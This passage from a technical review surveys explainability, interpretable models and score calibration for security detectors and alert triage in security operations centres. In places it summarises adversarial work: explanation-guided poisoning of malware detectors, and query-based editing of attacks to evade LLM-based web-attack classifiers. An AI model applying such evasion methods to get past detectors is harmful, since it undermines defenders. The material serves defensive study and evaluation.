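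Defences can also work against each other. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that requiring similar inputs to have similar explanations makes it harder to forge an explanation but easier to change a verdict without changing its explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the verdict does helps an attacker who wants to disrupt both. For alert triage, similar explanations for similar inputs seem the better choice, because the analyst sees an explanation only if the verdict is still "malicious". Mathematical guarantees of this property exist, but mostly for gradient-based methods.

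### Who should see an explanation

Nadeem and colleagues note that analysts and attackers read explanations in much the same way. A system that helps one may therefore help the other unless it limits access. Restricting access works best when an explanation contains something the attacker can't learn elsewhere. For instance, if a company trains a detector on its own traffic and outsiders can't query it, an intruder could learn from an explanation which servers the company considers normal. The employee whose laptop triggered the alert doesn't need that information.

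Secrecy gives much less protection to a product that attackers can buy, or to a detector they can imitate. Severi and colleagues trained a stand-in detector on 20% of the data and used its explanations to choose the pattern. The attack was only about 4 percentage points less effective than one based on all the data. The attacker never needed the vendor's explanations, so withholding them would not have helped.

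Withholding explanations from customers makes it harder for them to discover a detector's shortcuts. An attacker can find out by trial and error that adding "www." gets a domain name past it, but a customer who sees only verdicts may not find out until after an attack. A reasonable compromise is to show full explanations to analysts and auditors and less detail to people whose files the system blocks, unless the law entitles them to more. This fails if an intruder takes over an analyst's account. Limiting the number of explanations per account would at least slow down copying, and it need not hinder an analyst who reviews a few dozen alerts in a shift.

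## Interpretable detectors compared with black-box models

Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, unstable or forged, so some researchers want security teams to use detectors that people can read directly. Others fear that such detectors would miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than black-box models. Few published comparisons can settle the question, because such studies rarely fix the false-positive rate at a level a SOC could tolerate.

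### The case for readable models and the case against

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" at least some of the time. If a simple explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the actual calculation that produces the verdict.

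An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may never have used race itself.

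This argument applies most directly to surrogate models, which imitate a detector's verdicts. A Shapley value is narrower. It describes one feature's average contribution, and it can be exactly correct. Rudin objects that narrow explanations leave out too much. In one example, a heat map highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a husky and for a flute.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Rudin's claim applies to data with a clear structure and meaningful features. It draws on experience in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where people don't usually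 keep changing their behaviour to fool the model.

Supporters of black-box detectors reply that attacks often show up only in combinations of many weak clues, which a short list of rules or weights can miss. They also point out that small drops in detection matter. If a company receives 10,000 malicious files a year, a drop from 98% to 96% doubles the number it misses, from 200 to 400. An attacker who obtains a copy of a readable detector may also find it easier to evade.

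*DeepWeave* (2026) offers some evidence against hand-written rules, one kind of readable detector. It compares a combination of a neural network and rules with Suricata, a program that checks network traffic against written rules. The Suricata rules worked well only after the researchers had tailored them to published descriptions of the attacks in the test data, and even then they raised many more false alarms than DeepWeave. However, models can also learn readable rules from data, and DeepWeave itself uses rules.

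### Linear models, rules and additive models

A linear model adds up one weight per feature. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, used one to detect Android malware. Drebin lists an app's permissions, program calls, network addresses and other properties without running the app. Its score is the sum of the weights of the features that the app contains:

f(x) = Σ wₛ, over every feature s in app x

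Drebin flags an app if its score exceeds a threshold, and describes the features with the largest weights in stock sentences. For FakeInstaller, malware that sends expensive text messages, the top two features were a call that sends text messages (average weight 1.12) and the permission to send them (0.84).

Drebin detected 94% of malware while flagging 1% of benign apps. The Drebin paper calls the 1% false-positive rate acceptable because the average US smartphone had only 41 apps in 2012. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such phones would get about 4,100 false alarms.

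Decision trees and rule lists can capture combinations, such as a macro with a shell call, and are sometimes very short. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector entirely from learned rules. During training, a neural network turns each normal connection into a rule made up of ranges. For example, a connection with 14 outgoing packets and a mean packet length of 512 bytes might become a rule that accepts 9 to 22 packets and a mean length of 430 to 610 bytes. Another program then merges the rules without changing what they accept, after which the detector no longer needs the neural network. It raises an alert for any connection that fits no rule, and explains the alert by listing which of the nearest rule's conditions the connection failed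 to meet.

IDSForge therefore avoids the gap that Rudin describes. In the same evaluation, methods that extract rules from a finished detector disagreed with that detector on up to 7.17% of connections. But IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for one dataset. Although the rules are separate for each server and an analyst can read any one of them, nobody is likely to read them all. The explanation also depends on how the program measures which rule is nearest.

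Additive models lie between linear models and black boxes. They replace each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the predicted probability that the item is malicious, g converts it to log-odds, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve for one feature. A developer can plot every curve and see, for instance, that risk rises with the length of a command up to 500 characters and then stays flat. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced, learns the curves by making many small corrections, one feature at a time. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues instead train a small neural network for each feature. The inside of each network is hard to interpret, but it has only one input, so a plot can show everything it does.

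An additive model uses a separate curve for each feature, so it cannot represent interactions between features without extra terms. In log-odds, the document detector's score rises by 1.35 with only the macro and by 0.81 with only the shell call. An additive model would add these effects and score a document with both features at 0.49 instead of 0.9. It would therefore miss the only version that the detector flags at a threshold of 0.5. An extra term of 2.23 for the pair would correct this, but a detector with 135 features has 9,045 possible pairs, so a developer who wants a readable model has to leave most of them out.

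Kolicic, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems*, tested additive models on about 11,000 web addresses, some of which led to phishing sites. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random malicious item above a random benign one. An ordinary neural network reached 0.978 and an additive one 0.969. With Gaussian processes, another type of model, the ordinary version reached 0.955 and the additive version 0.952. The differences are small, but AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more alerts than a SOC could handle.

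### Readable models with unreadable features

Drebin's formula is simple, but a person may still struggle to learn much from its explanations. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) retrained it on several collections of apps, which produced up to 1.49 million features. Between 89% and 94% of the features were network addresses or names developers had given to parts of their apps. A malware author can change such a name without changing what the app does.

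Drebin's evaluation showed the five features with the largest weights, but these may account for little of the score. Daoudi and colleagues found that malicious apps had from four to more than a hundred features with positive weights. If an app has five features with weights of 0.6 and 95 with weights of 0.1, the top five contribute only 24% of the positive total. The top-five lists also varied within malware families, and those for 98 samples of one family contained 48 different features.

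The researchers found that about a thousandth of Drebin's features gave similar detection results as the full set. Many of the features that make Drebin hard to read may therefore add little accuracy.

Some detectors also hash their features, mapping a huge number of feature names to a fixed number of slots. If a million names share 1,000 slots, a weight of +0.8 on slot 417 could refer to any of about 1,000 names. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had turned a readable model into a black box by replacing the feature names with integers. Raw bytes are also hard to interpret. The three-byte tree that Trustee extracted from the VPN detector was short enough to read at a glance, but it took an expert to work out what the bytes meant. Even human-written rules can be opaque to the analysts who receive the alerts.

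### XSEC

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, designed XSEC, a neural network that produces an explanation along with each verdict. It works as follows:

1. During training, XSEC learns ten masks for each class, such as "malicious" and "benign". Each mask selects a few features and ignores the rest.
2. For a new item, a neural network converts each selection of features into a list of numbers.
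3. XSEC compares each list with a prototype, a typical pattern that it has learned for that mask. If d is the distance between them, the similarity is log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
4. A final layer combines the similarities into a probability for each class.
5. To explain the verdict, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the winning class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity.

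Suppose the best match has a similarity of 3 and its mask selects the macro and the shell call. The next match has a similarity of 1 and its mask selects the macro and the number of fonts. In the explanation, the macro then scores 4, the shell call 3 and the number of fonts 1.

XSEC is not readable in Rudin's sense, because the network in step 2 is still a black box. The explanation shows which features entered the network but not how the network used them, and each mask gives all its features equal weight. The explanation also omits the other prototypes, which can affect the probabilities.

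The researchers compared XSEC with a standard neural network on five tasks:

| Task | Detected by XSEC | Detected by standard network | False positives, XSEC | False positives, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.6% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Phishing websites | 94.8% | 96.0% | 7.10% | 3.80% |
| Network intrusion | 99.4% | 99.8% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 95.4% | 96.2% | 1.32% | 1.09% |
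| Types of network attack | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The figures for the last two tasks are averages over several classes. The Windows task was to sort malware into families, so a false positive there is malware that XSEC assigned to the wrong family, not a benign file that it flagged.

Shreekumar and colleagues call the loss in performance minimal. XSEC's average accuracy was 97.3%, less than one percentage point below the standard network's. But XSEC made 21 errors on 2,000 PDF files, compared with three for the standard network. Doubling the number of prototypes raised XSEC's accuracy on PDF files to 99.7% and eliminated its false positives, but made its explanations slightly less faithful. Some of the accuracy gap therefore comes from favoring better explanations over better detection.

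XSEC's explanations did well on fidelity. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked features and randomised the rest, XSEC preserved the original verdict best on three of the five tasks. When they randomised the top features instead, the best method was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the score changes. XSEC consistently outperformed LIME and SHAP.

XSEC scored a perfect 1.0 for stability, measured on the top ten features in two runs. LIME scored between 0.12 and 0.56, SHAP between 0.17 and 0.77, and LEMNA between 0.38 and 0.74 on the three tasks it could handle. xNIDS was also less stable than XSEC. But integrated gradients and occlusion also scored 1.0, as would any method without a random step. The test kept the trained model fixed, so it doesn't show whether a retrained XSEC would learn the same masks.

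XSEC probably learned a shortcut, which its design helped to expose but did not prevent. Its explanation for network intrusion gave high importance to the packets' minimum time to live, the same counter that had misled nPrintML. Most benign connections in the dataset had a value of 31, and attacks often had higher ones. XSEC wrongly flagged a benign connection with a value of 254. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset and note that LIME ranked the counter only 10th and 31st in two examples. However, LIME was explaining a different network, which may have relied on the counter less.

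### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

Two detectors with the same accuracy can produce very different workloads. Suppose a researcher tests both on equal numbers of malicious and benign events, and a SOC then runs them on a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events detected | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Benign events flagged | 1.0% | 0.1% |
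| Accuracy in the test | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| True alerts per day | 99 | 98 |
| False alerts per day | 9,999 | 1,000 |

Detector A finds about one more attack a day but raises 9,000 more false alarms. For a fair comparison, the researcher should raise A's threshold until it also flags only 0.1% of benign events. A might then detect 95% of attacks or only 60%, and the researcher can't tell which from its original accuracy.

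Even a good detector can miss much more malware when it is held to a lower false-positive rate. EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs, comes with a detector that combines many decision trees. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), this detector catches more than 98.2% of malware with a false-positive rate below 1%. With a rate below 0.1%, it catches only about 93%, so it misses roughly four times as much.

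Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many benign examples. The PDF test had only 1,000, so a single false alarm counted as 0.1%. One of the black-box networks in that test raised none, but its true rate could have been as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alerts a day in the SOC above.

### When readability costs accuracy

The best evidence that interpretable detectors miss more malware than black-box models comes from a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry, a sequence of neural networks. The organisers excluded any detector that flagged more than 1% of benign apps. Of the remaining detectors, DeepTrust caught the most unmodified malware, ahead of Drebin and two other linear detectors. All the entrants had access to the same training data and the same kinds of features, so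 the difference probably came from the models. The result doesn't show how the detectors would compare if they were allowed to flag only 0.1% of benign apps.

Other Android results suggest that the performance lost by using an interpretable detector depends on the data. *ADAPT* (2025) compares a support vector machine, the type of model behind Drebin, with boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret. The two performed about equally well on one dataset, but the support vector machine did much worse on another. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that a neural detector consistently outperformed Drebin and three others. However, all five detectors scored higher on one dataset than on another from the same years, partly because of how researchers had selected the apps. A comparison on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence for either type of model.

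Good features can matter more than a complex model, as Rudin argues. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) found that boosted trees using expert-designed features outperformed a neural network that read raw bytes. But Nadeem and colleagues class such tree ensembles as black boxes, so this result doesn't show that an interpretable model would have been enough.

IDSForge is the strongest sign that a detector can be interpretable without losing accuracy. It reached an F1 score of at least 98.79% on six network datasets, about the same as detectors trained on labelled attacks. But the F1 score depends on the share of attacks in the test data, which is usually far higher than on a real network. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of additive model, as comparable in accuracy to leading black-box models, but not specifically on security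 data. Kolicic and colleagues used security data but reported AUC and F1 scores without fixing a low false-positive rate.

Many SOCs have not measured how many more attacks a readable detector misses than a black-box one. A SOC could measure this by running both detectors on its own traffic, with thresholds that give each the same number of alerts per day, and counting the confirmed attacks each one catches.

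## How well detection scores express uncertainty

A score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack. Some detectors output a distance or a sum of weights, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Others estimate a probability, but the estimate holds only for data with the same kinds of attacks, in the same proportion, as the training set. An analyst who reads scores as probabilities may escalate too many alerts scored 0.9 or close a real attack scored 0.05.

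### Measuring calibration

*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) defines a malware detector as well calibrated if, for every score q, a share q of the files with that score are malware. Of 100 files that score 0.9, about 90 should be malicious. Calibration is different from accuracy. A detector that gave all malware 0.55 and all benign files 0.45 would classify every file correctly but would be badly calibrated. A detector could also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing malware from benign files, if it gave every file a score equal to the overall share of malware.

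To check calibration, a developer sorts labelled files into bins by score and draws a reliability diagram, which plots each bin's mean score against the share of its files that are malware. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and a point below the diagonal means the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₛ (Bₛ / N) × |share of malware in bin s − mean score in bin s|

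Bₛ is the number of files in bin s and N is the total. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 files:

| Score | Files | Mean score | Share that are malware | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 9,900 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 or above | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30, or about 0.013. A low ECE on mostly benign data is weak evidence about the scores on alerts, because analysts mostly see the high-scoring files, and in this example those scores are 30 percentage points too high. Li and colleagues therefore also report an unweighted error, which counts every bin equally and is 0.155 here. In their tests, DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware, had an ECE of 0.006 but an unweighted error of 0.104.

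### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train and calibrate detectors on equal numbers of malicious and benign items. On such data, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that an item is malicious are 9 to 1. The odds started at 1 to 1, so the item's features multiplied them by nine. If only 1% of items are malicious in practice, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 99, so an item with the same features has about an 8% chance of being malicious.

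In general, if the share of malicious items is π in the calibration data and π′ in practice:

corrected odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

| Score on half-malicious data | Chance of an attack if 1 in 100 items is malicious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

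At realistic base rates, the difference between scores of 0.99 and 0.999 matters far more than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. It is also hard to verify. A developer would need about 300 files with a score of 0.999, all of them malicious, to rule out a true malicious rate of 0.99 at the 5% significance level.

The formula uses the share of malicious items among everything the detector scores. Using the share among alerts would count the evidence twice, because items become alerts based on their scores. The formula also assumes that only the proportions of malicious and benign items have changed since calibration, not what each kind looks like.

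### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling corrects a neural network that is too confident overall. The developer sets aside some labelled data, takes the raw value z that the network computes just before its probability, and divides it by a number T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the T that makes the known labels most likely. When z = 4, the original probability is 0.98, and setting T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. One value of T applies to every item, so the method can't fix a detector that is overconfident about some kinds of files and underconfident about others.

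Isotonic regression is more flexible. It converts scores to probabilities using a step function that fits the labelled data as closely as possible without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of files have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 40%, 70% and 50% of them, respectively, are malware. The share of malware drops between the last two groups, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 60%.

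In an ensemble, the developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If two networks both output 0.5, both outputs indicate that the evidence is balanced. If one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement means the file is probably unlike the training data. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, measure this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at a probability of 0.5. The result is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second.

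Yumlembam and colleagues combined boosted trees with ten neural networks and accepted a verdict only if its probability was high enough. Calibration cut the number of accepted wrong verdicts from 147 to 96, out of about 310,000 Windows files. It also led the system to set aside about 1,300 more files, or roughly 25 extra reviews for each error avoided.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores and isotonic regression can only create ties, so neither can move an attack from the bottom of the queue to the top. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) argue in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that researchers should therefore test the ranking separately, by checking whether the least confident verdicts are the ones most often wrong.

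### Rejecting a verdict that fits no known class

A detector with two classes has to call even a completely new kind of file malicious or benign. Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, instead rejects verdicts on samples that don't resemble earlier members of the predicted class. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, made the method practical. Their simplest version works like this:

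1. The developer trains the detector on part of the labelled data and keeps the rest for calibration.
2. A program gives each calibration sample a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly it fits its class. For a linear detector, a sample is more nonconforming the closer it lies to the boundary between malicious and benign.
3. The detector gives a new sample a verdict, and the program computes the sample's nonconformity score.
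4. The program calculates a p-value, the share of calibration samples in the predicted class that fit at least as poorly.
5. If the p-value is below that class's threshold, the system rejects the verdict and sends the sample to a person or another tool.

For example, if only 20 of 1,000 known malicious apps fit the malicious class as poorly as a new app does, the new app's p-value is 0.02. A system with a threshold of 0.10 would reject the verdict that the app is malicious.

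Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin, the linear Android detector, on apps from 2014 and ran it on the next four years of apps without retraining. Its average F1 score was between 0.44 and 0.48. Among the verdicts that the conformal methods kept, the F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, compared with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80. The original Transcend would have needed an estimated 1.9 years of processor time, because it retrains the detector once for every training app. The simplest new version took 11.5 hours.

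Rejecting verdicts by raw probability did much worse, with F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.53. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the thresholds. With a single calibration set, ranking the verdicts in each class by p-value gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the boundary, and a linear detector's probabilities normally give that order too. Rejecting by p-value also fails when a new attack falls deep among the benign samples, because the attack gets a high p-value and the system keeps the wrong verdict.

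### What happens when the data change

Scores often become unreliable on data from a new source. Li and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on one collection of Android apps and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 64%, and its ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.359. Temperature scaling did not help, leaving the ECE at 0.363. The best method, which draws the network's weights from a learned distribution, reduced it only to 0.210. Part of the problem was the change in base rate, from about 12% malware in the first collection to 97% in the second. But accuracy averaged equally over the two classes also fell, from 98% to 78%, so the apps themselves must have differed.

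A detector can stay accurate on newer files but do much worse on a different mix of files. The combined detector that Yumlembam and colleagues trained on files from 2017 and 2018 was still 99% accurate on files from 2019 and 2020. Its accuracy was only 72% on a collection made up mostly of packed files, which attackers compress or scramble to hide their contents. On that collection, conformal rejection based on probabilities had an incorrect acceptance rate of 22.8%. Using the ensemble's uncertainty instead reduced the rate to 16%. Thresholds can also fail on new data even when the scores still rank files well. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), thresholds set on one malware collection missed about half the malware in another.

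Herzog and colleagues tested 16 combinations of an Android detector and a confidence measure over 30 months, retraining the detectors every month. The 400 least confident verdicts each month, about 12% of the total, contained between 17% and 31% of the errors. Reviewing those verdicts would have caught more errors than reviewing 400 at random, but would still have missed most of them. Among the 1% of verdicts that CADE's distance measure rated most confident, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the typical error rate.

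Rejecting uncertain verdicts lowered the F1 score of the remaining ones in nine of the 16 combinations, because the rejected verdicts included too many correct detections. F1 rose by 6 to 7 percentage points in the four combinations that used Barbero and colleagues' conformal methods. This supports conformal rejection, but the gain is far smaller than in the original test. In the newer study, the researchers retrained the detectors monthly and set the rejection thresholds without labels.

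In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested how detectors score new kinds of attack by withholding one family of web attacks at a time from training and calibration. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's own folders. ModernBERT, a small language model trained to detect attacks, gave 37% to 60% of these withheld attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks, depending on the training run. Averaging the runs didn't solve the problem. With temperature scaling or isotonic regression, the trained detectors still gave 20% to 33% of the withheld attacks probabilities that low. When the researchers let ModernBERT escalate 5% of benign requests, it escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks if it had trained on that family, but only 55% if it hadn't.

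Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better, although the researchers hadn't trained them. They escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family with the same allowance for benign requests. But the vendors don't disclose their training data, which may include these well-known attacks. Jev's scores also depended heavily on the source of the traffic. In an older, artificial dataset, it gave 92% of the benign requests an attack probability above 0.5.

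A conformal method can guarantee that it will close at most, say, 5% of attacks on average. The guarantee requires new attacks and calibration attacks to behave like random draws from the same pool. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that a withheld attack family breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks that worry analysts most.

### When attackers choose the input

Li and colleagues concluded that malware altered to evade detection can make calibration methods useless, and that uncertainty is not an effective way to detect such malware. An attacker may not even need to change the verdict. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes small changes to the input that raise or lower a model's confidence but leave its label the same. In a SOC that sorts alerts by score, a similar attack could push a real alert to the bottom of the queue, although the experiments did not test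 security detectors.

Showing the score to outsiders also helps attackers. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote a program that edited attacks and kept the versions to which Jev gave the lowest probabilities. Within 300 queries per attack, it got 43% of the attacks past Jev. But Jev's answers to the same input vary, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful versions, Jev escalated them 60% of the time. Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. Adding meaningless parameters to benign requests made Clef escalate 97% of them, which could overwhelm reviewers.

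Some newer conformal methods are designed to withstand altered inputs, but their tests can be easier than a real attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) tested its method on random changes to network traffic, not changes an attacker had optimised.

### Ways to show uncertainty

A numeric score is compact, but it can look more precise than the data justify. An analyst may prioritize an alert scored 0.93 over one scored 0.91 even when the detector's calibration error is ten times that difference. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" avoid this problem, but they hide where the boundaries lie, and two alerts with nearly the same score can get different labels.

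A frequency such as "about 1 in 12 alerts like this one was a real attack" makes the comparison with past alerts explicit. A SOC can calculate it from its own records and update it as attacks change. But the frequency depends on which past alerts count as similar, and it will be too low if analysts wrongly closed alerts about real attacks.

When a system has no usable verdict, abstaining misleads analysts less than a forced guess would, but they still have to investigate the case themselves. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) describes a system that looks for malware in snapshots of a computer's memory. It abstained on 42 of 43 snapshots because its measures of malicious and benign patterns were nearly the same for most of them. A SOC should judge an abstaining system by how many cases it leaves to analysts as well as by its accuracy on the rest.

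### Tying the score to the costs of errors

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't tell an analyst whether to escalate. That also depends on the cost of missing an attack, C_miss, and the cost of investigating a false alarm, C_false. If an alert has probability p of being real, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Escalation is cheaper when

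p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate alerts with at least a 1/11 chance of being real, or about 9%. When the base rate is 1%, a score of 0.9 calibrated on half-malicious data means only an 8% chance, so the analyst should close the alert. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 1% and the analyst should escalate. The formula assumes every false alarm costs the same. When a team has more escalations than it can handle, each false alarm also delays real cases, so the threshold should be higher.

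Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, built this threshold into a proposed display that shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close. They compared three conditions on UNSW-NB15, a public network dataset, treating each record as an alert. The baseline display showed only the verdict, and alerts scoring at least 0.5 were escalated. The "misaligned" display showed the raw score, and escalation required a score of 0.7. The "aligned" display showed the calibrated probability, and the threshold was 0.09 because the researchers weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

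| Model | Condition | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

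A program applied the three thresholds and no people took part, so the experiment shows what would happen if analysts followed each rule exactly. It didn't test whether analysts who see raw scores wait for 0.7, or whether they would follow a recommendation to escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being real.

The aligned condition changed both the calibration and the threshold, and most of its advantage may come from the lower threshold. The comparison doesn't include a rule that escalates everything, which would miss no attacks and have a cost of 1 per benign record. The misaligned condition wasn't always worse than the baseline, since its cost was slightly lower with the random forest.

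The uncertainty label marks alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates them automatically. The rule never changes a decision, because these alerts are already far above the escalation threshold of 0.09. An alert with a probability of 0.09 is labeled "low uncertainty", even though the choice between escalating and closing it is close. The label would be more useful if it marked alerts near the threshold.

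Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, who would each judge the same alerts under all three conditions. The study would record their decisions, how long they take and, optionally, how confident they feel.

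## Tests of alert explanations written by language models

A language model can turn an alert into a few sentences that an analyst reads in seconds. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that some SOCs have experimented with this for reports. But an explanation can contain facts about the event, claims about the detector and guesses added by the language model, and no single test can check all three.

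### Three demands on one explanation

A written explanation should agree with the records it describes, which is called grounding. It should also match what the model that produced the verdict relied on, whether that model is a separate detector or the language model itself. This is called fidelity.

Suppose the records for the accounts laptop show that PowerShell started a script called get_keys.ps1 at 02:04, that the script contacted a server no other company machine has contacted, and that it then downloaded a 4 MB file. The unfamiliar server added 0.30 to the detector's score and the hour added 0.05. The detector doesn't receive script names. A language model reads the records and writes:

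1. PowerShell ran a script at 02:04 that contacted a server new to the company.
2. The late hour is the strongest sign of an attack.
3. The script then copied the payroll database to the server.
4. Its name, get_keys.ps1, suggests that it steals passwords.

Suppose also that the language model gives its own verdict of "malicious", and that tests show this verdict depends on the name, the server and the file transfer but not on the hour.

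| Sentence | Do the records support it? | Does it match the detector? | Does it match the language model's own basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New server | Yes | Yes, the server added 0.30 | Yes |
| 2. Late hour | They confirm the hour, but not that it is the strongest sign | No, the hour added only 0.05 | No |
| 3. Payroll database | No, they show a download | No, the detector has no such feature | Yes, if the model misread the download |
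| 4. Script name | They confirm the name, but password theft is a guess | No, the detector never received the name | Yes |

Sentence 3 makes a false claim about the laptop, but it may faithfully describe why the language model chose "malicious". A developer would want to see that mistake, but an analyst who believed the sentence might report a data theft that never happened.

An explanation can also mislead by omission, even if each of its sentences passes every check. For example, if the IT department had scheduled the script, the explanation could leave that out and every sentence in it could still be true.

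### Tracing claims to records

The most direct test of grounding is to split the text into claims and look for a record that supports each one. The example makes five claims about the laptop: the script's name, when it ran, that it contacted the server, that the server was new to the company, and that the script copied the database. The records support four, a score of 80%. But the false claim is the one most likely to start an emergency, so a tester should report which claims failed as well as how many.

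Some claims can't be checked against a single log entry. To confirm that the server is new to the company, someone has to search the network records of every machine over a stated period. A claim that nothing else happened is only as reliable as the search that supports it. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often dismissed attacks after such searches found nothing.

The language model may also receive only part of the log. One malware recording used in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) produced 47,991 log entries, too many to give the model in full. The system used queries to extract relevant events, such as file downloads and high-severity alerts. If a query misses the entry about scheduled maintenance, the explanation can match everything the model received and still be wrong about the event. A tester therefore needs to search the full log for missing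 evidence.

### Entailment scores

One text entails another if the first supports the claims in the second. "The script contacted an outside server" entails "the laptop used the network", but not "the laptop sent out payroll data". A language model can rate entailment for thousands of explanations.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, asked five models to look for attacks in 51 recorded scenarios from Windows and Linux machines and to explain their findings. Whenever a model correctly found an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the explanation with a reference paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written that paragraph from the known steps of the attack. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores were:

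| Task | Average entailment score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an alert was a real attack | 3.79 |
| Finding how an attacker reached other machines | 4.64 |
| Finding how an attacker kept access to a machine | 4.42 |
| Finding stolen data | 4.23 |

Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations to check the language model's scores. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.58. In both comparisons, the ratings were within one point of each other 93% of the time, but that is not a demanding standard when average scores are around 4.

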